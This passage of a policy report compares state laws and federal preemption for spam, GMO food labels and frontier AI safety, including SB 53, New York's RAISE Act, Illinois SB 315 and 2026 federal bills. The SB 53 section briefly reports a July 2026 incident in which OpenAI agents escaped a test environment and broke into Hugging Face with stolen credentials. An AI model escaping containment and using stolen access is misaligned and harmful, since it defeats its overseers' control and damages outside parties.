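| Who may sue | Recipients, internet providers and the state attorney general | Federal agencies, state officials and internet providers, but not ordinary recipients |
| Fixed damages per message | $1,000 | Up to $250 for states; for providers, up to $100 for false sender information and $25 for other violations |
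| Usual cap on fixed damages | $1 million per incident | $2 million for states, $1 million for providers |

CAN-SPAM allows a company to send an advertisement to 10,000 Californians who never asked for it, if the advertisement is honest and includes the company's postal address and a working way to opt out. Under SB 186, damages for the same mailing would have reached the $1 million cap after the first 1,000 messages, although the law lowered the cap to $100,000 in some cases.

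CAN-SPAM is stricter about dishonest messages. It bans false sender information and misleading subject lines, and its caps on damages do not apply to false sender information. Courts can triple the damages for deliberate violations. But state officials can sue a company for ignoring opt-out requests only if they find a pattern, and they cannot sue a company while a federal agency is suing it over the same violation.

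### How courts read the exception for deceptive messages

CAN-SPAM preempts any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except to the extent that the law "prohibits falsity or deception". States also kept their general laws on trespass, contracts and torts, and their laws on fraud and computer crime.

The exception could have preserved much of state spam law, since Congress had found that most spam was fraudulent or deceptive in some way. But courts have read it narrowly. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a small internet company sought damages under Oklahoma law for cruise advertisements with inaccurate sender information. The messages also gave the advertiser's real contact details, so the errors misled nobody about who had sent them. A federal appeals court held that CAN-SPAM preempted state claims over such immaterial errors. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009),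 another appeals court rejected a claim under Washington's law over sender names that did not clearly identify the marketer.

Federal law preempted most state spam laws, but Snell & Wilmer's *California's Anti-Spam Statute* describes the state's section on deceptive email as an exception. Californians can therefore still sue over a materially false subject line, but not over an honest advertisement they never requested. CompliancePoint's *Beyond CAN-SPAM* puts the damages for deceptive email at $1,000 per message in California and $500 in Washington.

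California probably lost more from this than the wording suggests, because Murray had wanted to pursue advertisers with bank accounts and reputations, and those companies are the least likely to lie about who they are.

### Vermont's label and the companies that adopted it

Supporters of labels for genetically modified food had spent more than a decade unsuccessfully asking Congress and federal agencies for a national rule, according to The National Provisioner's *Vermont GMO labeling law goes into effect July 1*. Vermont passed its own law, Act 120, in 2014.

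From July 1, 2016, Vermont's Act 120 required foods sold in shops to carry words such as "produced with genetic engineering" if genetically modified material made up more than 0.9% of their weight. Most foods containing meat or poultry were exempt. The act also barred manufacturers from calling genetically engineered food "natural". Shops had until January 1, 2017, to sell older stock, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Vermont GMO Labeling Law* explains.

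Food companies first challenged the law in court. In April 2015 a federal judge refused to suspend it, though some of the industry's free speech claims survived (Covington's *Court Allows Vermont’s GMO Labeling Law to Go into Effect* (2015)). Unless they won an appeal, companies needed Congress to act before July 2016.

Some companies restricted what they sold in Vermont, according to *Vermont Driving Push for Federal GMO Labeling Law*, from Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, but others, including Campbell's and Mars, changed their labels across the country. They did so even though only about one American in 500 lives in Vermont, which should have made it an easy market to leave.

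Printing a few more words on a package costs almost nothing, but keeping Vermont's packages separate from those for neighboring states is expensive. A very small state can therefore set a de facto national standard if its rule is cheap to follow. For many companies, the larger potential cost was lost sales if the label frightened shoppers, a risk they would face in every state where they used it.

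### The federal label of 2016

The House passed a bill in 2015 that would have created a voluntary national label, but it stalled in the Senate. Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat, and Pat Roberts, a Kansas Republican, then negotiated a compromise that made disclosure compulsory. The Senate passed it 63 to 30 on July 7, 2016 (Morgan Lewis' *One Step Closer to a National GMO Labeling Law*, 2016), and President Obama signed it on July 29 (Keller and Heckman's *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law*). Vermont stopped enforcing Act 120 on August 2 (Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule*, 2020).

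The federal law let manufacturers choose among words, a symbol and a digital link, such as a QR code. It left most other details to the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which finished its rule in December 2018. A court order will change that rule in 2028.

| | Vermont's Act 120 | Federal rule since 2022 | Federal rule from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "Genetic engineering" | "Bioengineered" | "Bioengineered" |
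| Form, for most companies | Words on the package | Words, symbol, QR code or text-message service | Words or symbol |
| Highly refined ingredients from modified crops, such as corn oil | Covered | Exempt if modified genetic material is undetectable | Covered, unless USDA sets a minimum amount |

Congress overrode state labeling rules at once but gave USDA two years to write a replacement, and companies did not have to comply with the new rule until January 1, 2022. No American law required these labels for almost five and a half years after the federal law was signed. Enforcement is also weak. USDA can audit a company's records but cannot recall food over a missing label.

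### Court rulings on the federal rule

Retailers and consumer groups challenged USDA's rule in 2020. A federal appeals court ruled on three points in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (Collins, 2025).

The first concerned refined ingredients. The statute covers food that "contains" modified genetic material, and USDA had decided that food did not contain such material if approved methods could not detect it. Collins answered that a substance can be present in amounts too small for a particular test to detect. USDA's rule also let a company rely on a refining process it had tested once, even if a later test could detect material that the first had missed.

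On the second point, the court let USDA require the word "bioengineered", although the challengers thought shoppers would better understand "genetically engineered" or "GMO".

The third point was the QR code. Congress had told USDA to study whether digital links gave shoppers enough access to the disclosure and, if not, to add a comparable option. The study found that they did not, but USDA still let companies disclose by QR code alone and added a text-message service they could use instead. A lower court had found both the QR code and text-message provisions unlawful but left them in force. The appeals court told the lower court to void them.

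On August 3, 2026, the lower court voided the QR code, text-message and refined-food provisions effective January 1, 2028, refusing USDA's request to wait until 2029. The date holds whether or not USDA has finished a new rule (Haynes Boone, *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes*, 2026). The change could bring labels to chips, sodas and other products that use refined corn oil or sugar (Zimmerman, *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, 2026). Inklebarger (2026) gives an estimate in the title of an article, *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*.

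That estimate may prove too high. Collins also held that USDA may set an amount of modified material below which a food needs no label. USDA could use that power in a new rule to exempt many refined ingredients again.

### Whether one outlier state provoked Congress

Fu and Phillips-Robins call Vermont's law the clearest example of Congress acting against a single outlier. No other state had a general labeling requirement in force at the time. But they add that the industry also worried that more states would follow.

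Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect only when enough other states had passed similar ones. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, about half the states, including New York, had bills or ballot initiatives pending. JD Supra's *Vermont Act 120 and Beyond* counts 14 states with pending legislation, in addition to the three that had passed laws. Many of these proposals would have failed. Voters in California, Washington, Colorado and Oregon had rejected labeling measures between 2012 and 2014. Still, a New York law could have helped trigger those in Connecticut and Maine, so companies had reason to fear that several large markets would follow Vermont.

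The outlier explanation fits spam a little better. Dozens of states already had spam laws, and marketers had lived with them for years. Then, in the autumn of 2003, one large state adopted a rule that threatened their business model. Differences between state laws mattered too, and Congress cited them in CAN-SPAM, but marketers would not have gone to Congress so quickly over differences that did not threaten their business.

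In both cases, companies objected to what the strict state law required as well as to the lack of uniformity. Carmakers and appliance makers accepted demanding federal standards to escape differing state ones. Email marketers and food companies sought and got federal rules that were also easier to comply with.

Scientific opinion helped the food companies. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified foods posed no added risk, and many thought prominent labels would mislead shoppers. That made a discreet disclosure easier for both parties to defend. But scientific opinion can't explain weak federal laws in general, because Congress described spam as harmful, and in 1965 the scientific evidence supported a stronger cigarette warning.

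### The effective date as a deadline for Congress

Congress passed both federal laws close to the date the state law took effect. Vermont enacted its labeling law more than two years before the Senate passed the federal replacement, which came six days after the labels became compulsory. California's spam law was due to take effect 100 days after it was signed, and Congress completed the federal law within 84 days of that signing.

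While a state law's effective date is far off, companies can wait for a court to block it. As the date approaches, they have to start spending money to comply, and their requests to Congress become urgent. Companies that oppose regulation usually benefit when Congress delays, but once the state law takes effect, delay leaves them subject to it.

Supporters of the state law can use the same pressure. In 2016 food companies needed a bill soon, and it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so senators who favored labels could hold out for better terms. This probably helps explain why a voluntary label in 2015 became a compulsory one a year later.

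A deadline is not enough by itself to make Congress act. California's privacy law took effect in 2020, and Congress still has not replaced it. The spam deadline worked quickly partly because, as Archie's account implies, a federal bill was already moving through Congress. California's spam law gave Congress a reason to finish that bill by New Year.

Preempting a state rule near its effective date also prevents anyone from learning how it works in practice. Daloz (2015), testifying to a House committee for Vermont's attorney general, argued that states test policies that, "given time to mature", the whole country later adopts. Vermont's labeling rule was in force for four weeks, while shops were still selling old stock, and California's consent rule was never tried.

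### What the states gained

People in the 12 states without a spam law gained a right to opt out and a ban on deceptive messages. But SB 186 mainly sped up the federal law, since Congress would probably have passed a similar one fairly soon anyway. Californians lost the consent rule and the right to sue over unwanted mail, and Congress has restored neither in more than two decades.

Vermont's labeling law has a better claim than the state spam laws to have benefited the whole country. Campaigns for a federal label had failed for more than a decade, and even with Vermont's Act 120 due to take effect, the House supported only voluntary labeling. Without Act 120, Congress would have been very unlikely to require a national label in 2016. Although the federal law was weak, it imposed duties that its critics could enforce in court, and their lawsuit has brought the federal label closer to Vermont's.

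Federal preemption left Vermonters without a clear label for years, and shoppers elsewhere lost the national labels that some companies might have kept using because of Vermont's law. The state's congressional delegation opposed the federal law as too weak, according to JD Supra's *New Federal Law Will Require Disclosure*. The Vermont Legislature has kept the labeling requirement in its statutes, but the requirement has no effect unless Congress lifts the preemption.

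## State laws on frontier AI and the federal response

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI since September 2025. The three laws share most of their definitions and mainly require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. Congress rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025 and has passed no national rules. Several federal proposals in 2026 would have overridden state laws, but the three leading bills in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

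### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, has called it a liability law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS, notes that the bill would have placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power as well as on developers. It also would have required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down completely. Technology companies fought the bill, and Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied stringent standards to basic AI functions.

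Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency and whistleblower protections. Wiener included both in SB 53, which he calls a transparency law. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that number. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies qualify.

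The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

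- publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
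- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against them.

The law largely lets the developer decide what its framework contains. The framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds and safeguards, but the law sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that a developer with a lax framework can comply with the law by following that framework.

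Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which may not exceed $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some categories of safety incident to incidents that cause harm.

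A July 2026 incident shows why the narrower definition matters. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). SB 53 requires a developer to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also requires a report if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but a break-in that injured nobody would probably meet neither condition.

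### New York, Illinois and other states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The original act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

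Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amendments removed the audit requirement and the restriction on releases, cut the penalties by 90%, and replaced many of New York's definitions with California's, some nearly word for word.

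Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It restored the yearly independent audit that New York had dropped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and only five legislators, all Republican senators, voted against it, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without established national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, warned that a company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework.

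| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

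The three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can meet all the usual reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The laws could still diverge, because New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, while California's agency has no similar power.

Massachusetts and Michigan have considered similar bills. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California has also passed SB 813, which creates a voluntary system for approving independent organizations to assess AI models (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

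CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. The history of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act supports this. Illinois is a partial exception because it added a requirement that California and New York had considered and dropped.

### Whether companies treat SB 53 as a national standard

Many observers already describe the state laws as a national standard. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have "effectively established" one. Illinois lawmakers estimated that these states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. Brookings argued that companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, and Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* said they would probably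 treat California's rules as national.

These are predictions based on market size and companies' incentives. None of these accounts names a company that changed its practices outside California because of SB 53. Brookings compares SB 53 to California's privacy law, but there is little evidence that companies extended that law nationwide.

AI developers' practice of publishing safety frameworks mostly predates SB 53. In May 2024, 20 AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which called for public safety frameworks. SB 53 states that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing such frameworks as a best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. Anthropic said that the law's requirements largely matched its existing practices. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of the law's influence. The evidence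 would be stronger if a company began publishing only when SB 53 required it, or kept a safeguard it would otherwise have dropped.

The predictions are still plausible, because the compliance inequality favors a single national version of both a published framework and a trained model. Illinois's audits may also have national reach, because the company-wide framework that an auditor checks for Illinois also protects people in other states.

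Legal enforcement will remain more local. Cooley notes that SB 53 does not specify its territorial reach and that California courts generally presume state laws do not apply outside the state. New York's RAISE Act covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which probably includes every major commercial model, but only New York's officials can enforce it.

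OpenAI has endorsed state coordination as a step toward national rules. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois senate committee that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". She also said the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety.

### How a developer can follow a federal standard instead

All three state laws let developers meet some state duties by following a federal standard. In California it works as follows:

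1. A federal law, regulation or guidance document sets rules for reporting critical safety incidents. The rules must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. The Office of Emergency Services designates the document by regulation.
3. A developer declares that it intends to follow the federal standard.
4. California then treats the developer as complying with its own incident reporting rules for as long as the developer meets the federal ones. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates SB 53.
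5. If the federal standard no longer meets the conditions, the office must withdraw the designation.

California had made a similar concession on greenhouse gases from cars, and in both cases it kept a way to return to its own rules if the federal ones became weaker.

SB 53's clause covers only incident reporting and accepts only American federal standards, although Brookings describes it as accepting "comparable federal standards, like those in the EU AI Act". New York's clause has the same scope, and developers that use it must also send the state copies of their federal reports. Illinois would also accept a federal standard in place of its framework and audit requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. But the federal standard must require independent audits at least as rigorous as the state's.

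Newsom went beyond the clause in his SB 53 signing message, writing that if Washington adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California would need to align its law with them so that companies did not face duplicate or conflicting rules (Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*). He encouraged the legislature to do this while keeping "the high bar established by SB 53". The message does not bind the legislature or a later governor, but it publicly described the kind of federal law California would accept.

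These clauses give the states some legal protection, because a court is less likely to find that a state law obstructs a federal one if companies can satisfy both by following the federal rules. But the clauses cannot protect state laws that Congress expressly preempts, and SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Because a guidance document is enough, the states could also accept a standard that Congress never voted on, and one may be emerging. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Whether that instruction could qualify in Illinois would depend on how rigorous the audits are and whether a federal document makes them mandatory.

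### The failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, while the New York and California bills were still moving through their legislatures. Sponsors tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, shortened it to five years, and exempted laws that treat AI the same as other technologies, but the Senate still rejected it 99 to 1 that summer.

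Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November, through the annual defense bill. Bullock (2025) wrote in *AI Federalism* that supporters of preemption would probably have to offer real federal rules in exchange, since an ordinary bill needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate. Hayden (2026) recorded in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the second attempt also failed.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created a federal litigation task force and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

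Like the April 2025 order on state climate laws, the executive order on state AI laws cannot preempt state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court to block them. No federal statute sets general safety rules for frontier models, so anyone challenging SB 53 would probably have to argue that it burdens interstate commerce or that its disclosure requirements violate free speech. The administration can withhold grants only where the law allows it, and a state can keep its AI law by giving up the money.

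The order did not stop states from acting. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. In June 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. The threat may have influenced other states, but that is hard to tell from the laws that passed. For example, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed its law against algorithmic discrimination when a federal proposal singled it out in July. That law did not address frontier safety.

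In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a short outline for a national AI law. The outline called for light federal rules and for preempting existing and future state laws.

### The June 2026 draft and its three-year preemption

Federal interest in frontier safety grew after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring government review of such models before release, but its June order made the review voluntary.

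On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, using the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A 30-day violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

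In exchange, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill drew no distinction between federalizing a state law and preempting it. The draft would also have preempted a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

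Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. This was the draft's main drawback, since no state could have responded to a new danger in AI development by tightening its own rules before the three years ended. But the draft offered much more on frontier safety than the 2025 moratorium had, because it would have extended duties close to California's to the whole country, with much larger penalties. Bullock had argued that preemption should extend only as far as the federal rules that replace state law, and in this area the draft came fairly close to that.

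### Federal proposals in the autumn of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act, was before the House as H.R. 9925 by late July, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI immediately and to preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry.

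Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on October 16. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

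By December 4, Congress had three more ambitious proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
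|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| Federal safety rules | No binding standards | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

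If one of these bills passed in its current form, it would set a federal floor. Illinois could keep its audits, and California could strengthen SB 53. Sponsors may still bargain away the states' power to set stricter rules, because the bills have not yet been through the negotiations in which earlier Congresses usually settled preemption.

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will then decide which bills reach a vote, and Republicans will no longer be able to put a moratorium into a budget bill over Democratic objections. Transformer's November 2026 article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The current bills will lapse when the new Congress meets, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

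A new federal law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including some Republicans, and then President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In March the White House asked for a law that would override state rules, which the three December bills would not do. But Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to approving models before release, so the president may object less to the act's federal rules than to its treatment of state law.

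The elections also leave the December 2025 order in place. The litigation task force can sue states without new legislation. Only the president, a court, or Congress can stop its work, and Congress would have to pass a law or cut off its funding. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, two days before the new Congress is due to convene.

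## What separated lasting national standards from federal override

The federal government has neither adopted nor overridden the state laws on frontier AI. In eight of the earlier cases, it adopted the state rules, overrode them, or did both at once.

| Case | First state law, then federal action | States involved by then | What industry wanted | Federal rule compared with the lead state's | What states could still do | Position in December 2026 |
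|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | 1959, 1965 (6 years) | California; others preparing limits | One national standard | About as strict | California could set its own limits; others could copy them from 1977 | Federal smog limits in force; California's waivers under attack |
| Greenhouse gases from cars | 2002, 2009 (7 years) | California and more than a dozen others | One national standard | Looser at first, then nearly equal | California kept its own limits in reserve | No federal limits since EPA's repeal; California's waivers in dispute |
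| Appliances | 1974, 1987 (13 years) | California; others considering standards | Uniform standards and broad preemption | Stricter over time | Very little for covered products | In force, minus four recent rules |
| Refrigerants (HFCs) | 2018, 2020 (2 years) | California, Washington, Vermont and several more | A national phase-down, preferably with preemption | Stronger | Set stricter rules, with narrow exceptions | In force |
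| Cigarette warnings | No state law before the federal one of 1965 | New York and others preparing rules | Protection from regulators | Weaker than the FTC's rule | Sue over fraud; restrict sales and smoking | In force, with stronger wording |
| Tobacco sales at 21 | 2015, 2019 (4 years) | 19 | A national age of 21 | The same | Set a higher age | In force |
| Spam | 1997, 2003 (6 years) | 38 | A federal law before California's took effect | Weaker | Punish deception | In force |
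| Modified-food labels | 2013, 2016 (3 years) | Vermont; Connecticut and Maine had conditional laws | Relief from Vermont's label | Weaker | No separate labels | In force, with changes due in 2028 |

In the seven cases that began with a state law, the median wait for federal action was six years. In five other cases, states acted but no general federal rule followed.

| Case | First state action | How far it spread | Federal attempts |
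|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach notices | 2002 | All 50 states | Rules for some industries only |
| Consumer privacy | 2018 | 23 states | Three major bills since 2022, none passed |
| Fire-safe cigarettes | 2000 | All 50 states | Bills from 1974 on, none passed |
| Tobacco marketing | Lawsuits from 1994 | 46 states signed one contract | A Senate bill failed in 1998 |
| Carbon markets | First market opened in 2009 | The Northeast, California and Washington | A House bill died in the Senate in 2010 |

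The federal rule was weak in three cases: cigarette warnings, Vermont's labels and California's consent rule for email. These measures all made it easier for customers to refuse, either by putting them off a product or by letting them keep advertisers out. The rules for cars, appliances and refrigerants changed how companies made products that people kept buying, and in those cases the federal rule came close to the lead state's or went beyond it.

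Nutrition labels are an exception. Many states began considering food labeling bills in the late 1980s, and manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the George H. W. Bush administration doubted at first that preemption was necessary, and state leaders expected weak federal rules. Congress instead wrote tough rules, which states could enforce but not change.

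SB 53 is a disclosure law, which makes it more like the labeling laws than the emissions rules behind the catalytic converter. But few customers will read a safety framework before buying a subscription, so the law threatens sales much less than a warning on a package does.

### Industry's wish to escape differing rules

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that inconsistent state regulation leads an industry to lobby for uniform federal law. Their evidence, as DeShazo and Freeman recount in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), came from the first major federal air pollution laws. Before those laws, carmakers and soft coal producers faced state laws that were growing stricter and less consistent.

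The theory fits cars, appliances and refrigerants well, as long as the emphasis is on "inconsistent". The number of state laws predicts very little. Every state has a breach law and a fire-safe cigarette law, yet companies could manage without a federal statute in both cases, because meeting one early notification deadline or using one kind of cigarette paper satisfied all the states. The theory doesn't fit the higher tobacco age at all, since differing ages cost manufacturers almost nothing. It also can't explain how strict a federal law will be. At least some large companies wanted federal action in all eight cases, but the results ranged from much weaker than the lead state's rule to stronger.

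The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions, so by themselves they give developers little reason to seek a federal law. State AI law as a whole varies far more. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual imagery, for example, and 17 acted on political advertising. A broad preemption clause aimed at that larger body of law would displace the frontier laws too, as the 2025 moratorium would have.

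State legislators face a trade-off. Copying each other's laws makes compliance cheaper and preemption less urgent, but it also gives developers less reason to accept demanding federal rules in exchange for uniformity.

### When both sides go to Congress

DeShazo and Freeman kept this account of industry and added its opponents. State climate laws left environmental groups unsatisfied, so they also went to Congress, asking for a federal floor while companies asked for a ceiling. Federal law becomes likely when the two demands converge, which they call "hitting the regulatory sweet spot". The form of that law, however, depends mostly on what the main interest groups want, the nature of the problem and which tools suit the businesses concerned, and much less on what the states have done.

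The article predicted in 2007 that American climate legislation would soon include a carbon market. The House built its 2009 bill around one, but Congress never enacted it. *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* offers a reason. It argues that federal air pollution law came about because older, heavily developed states were already moving toward regulation and gained a competitive advantage when minimum standards also bound less developed states. With climate change, most states stood to lose in the short and medium term. This theory explains the carbon market's failure better than it explains laws on products sold everywhere, such as cigarettes.

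Even a state's clear interest may now have less influence in Congress. Karapin (2024) finds that party differences have overshadowed state interests there as environmental policy has polarized. Congressional Republicans opposed tax credits for electric vehicles and renewable energy that would have disproportionately benefited Republican-governed states. The bargains of 1967 and 1987 would be harder to strike today. The refrigerant law and the higher tobacco age passed recently, but each as part of a large year-end spending package.

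The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 was an attempt at this kind of bargain for AI. It offered twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal programs into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Both sides had gone to Congress by then, but there were not yet any terms that both would accept.

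### One state with special authority

Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, thought Elliott and colleagues had the sequence backwards for climate policy. In *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change* (2008), she argues that federal law first enabled the leading states to lead. Congress gives one state or a group of states special authority while also holding them to national standards, and those states and the federal government then take turns tightening the rules. Carlson counts at least nine rounds of car emission standards, in which the federal government typically followed California within a year or two.

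Carlson's other example began in Congress:

1. In 1990 Congress created a national market in allowances for sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. It also set up a commission of northeastern states to deal with ozone that drifts across their borders.
2. Those states built their own market for nitrogen oxides on the federal model. From 1999 to 2002, emissions came in 11% to 20% under the cap each year.
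3. EPA extended the idea to 11 more states, many of them in the Midwest and South.
4. The northeastern states used the same design for RGGI, their carbon market.

Carlson suggested extending the approach to appliances by letting California try stricter standards while other states remained preempted.

The history of car standards supports this account better than any of its rivals, but there are hardly any other examples. No state had special authority over cigarettes, email or food labels. The arrangement also needs two willing governments. Carlson (2013), in *The President, Climate Change, and California*, advised President Obama to keep building on California's work and thought a national carbon market might be possible under existing executive authority. No such market followed. Greenhouse gas limits for cars did, but EPA has since used its own authority to repeal them.

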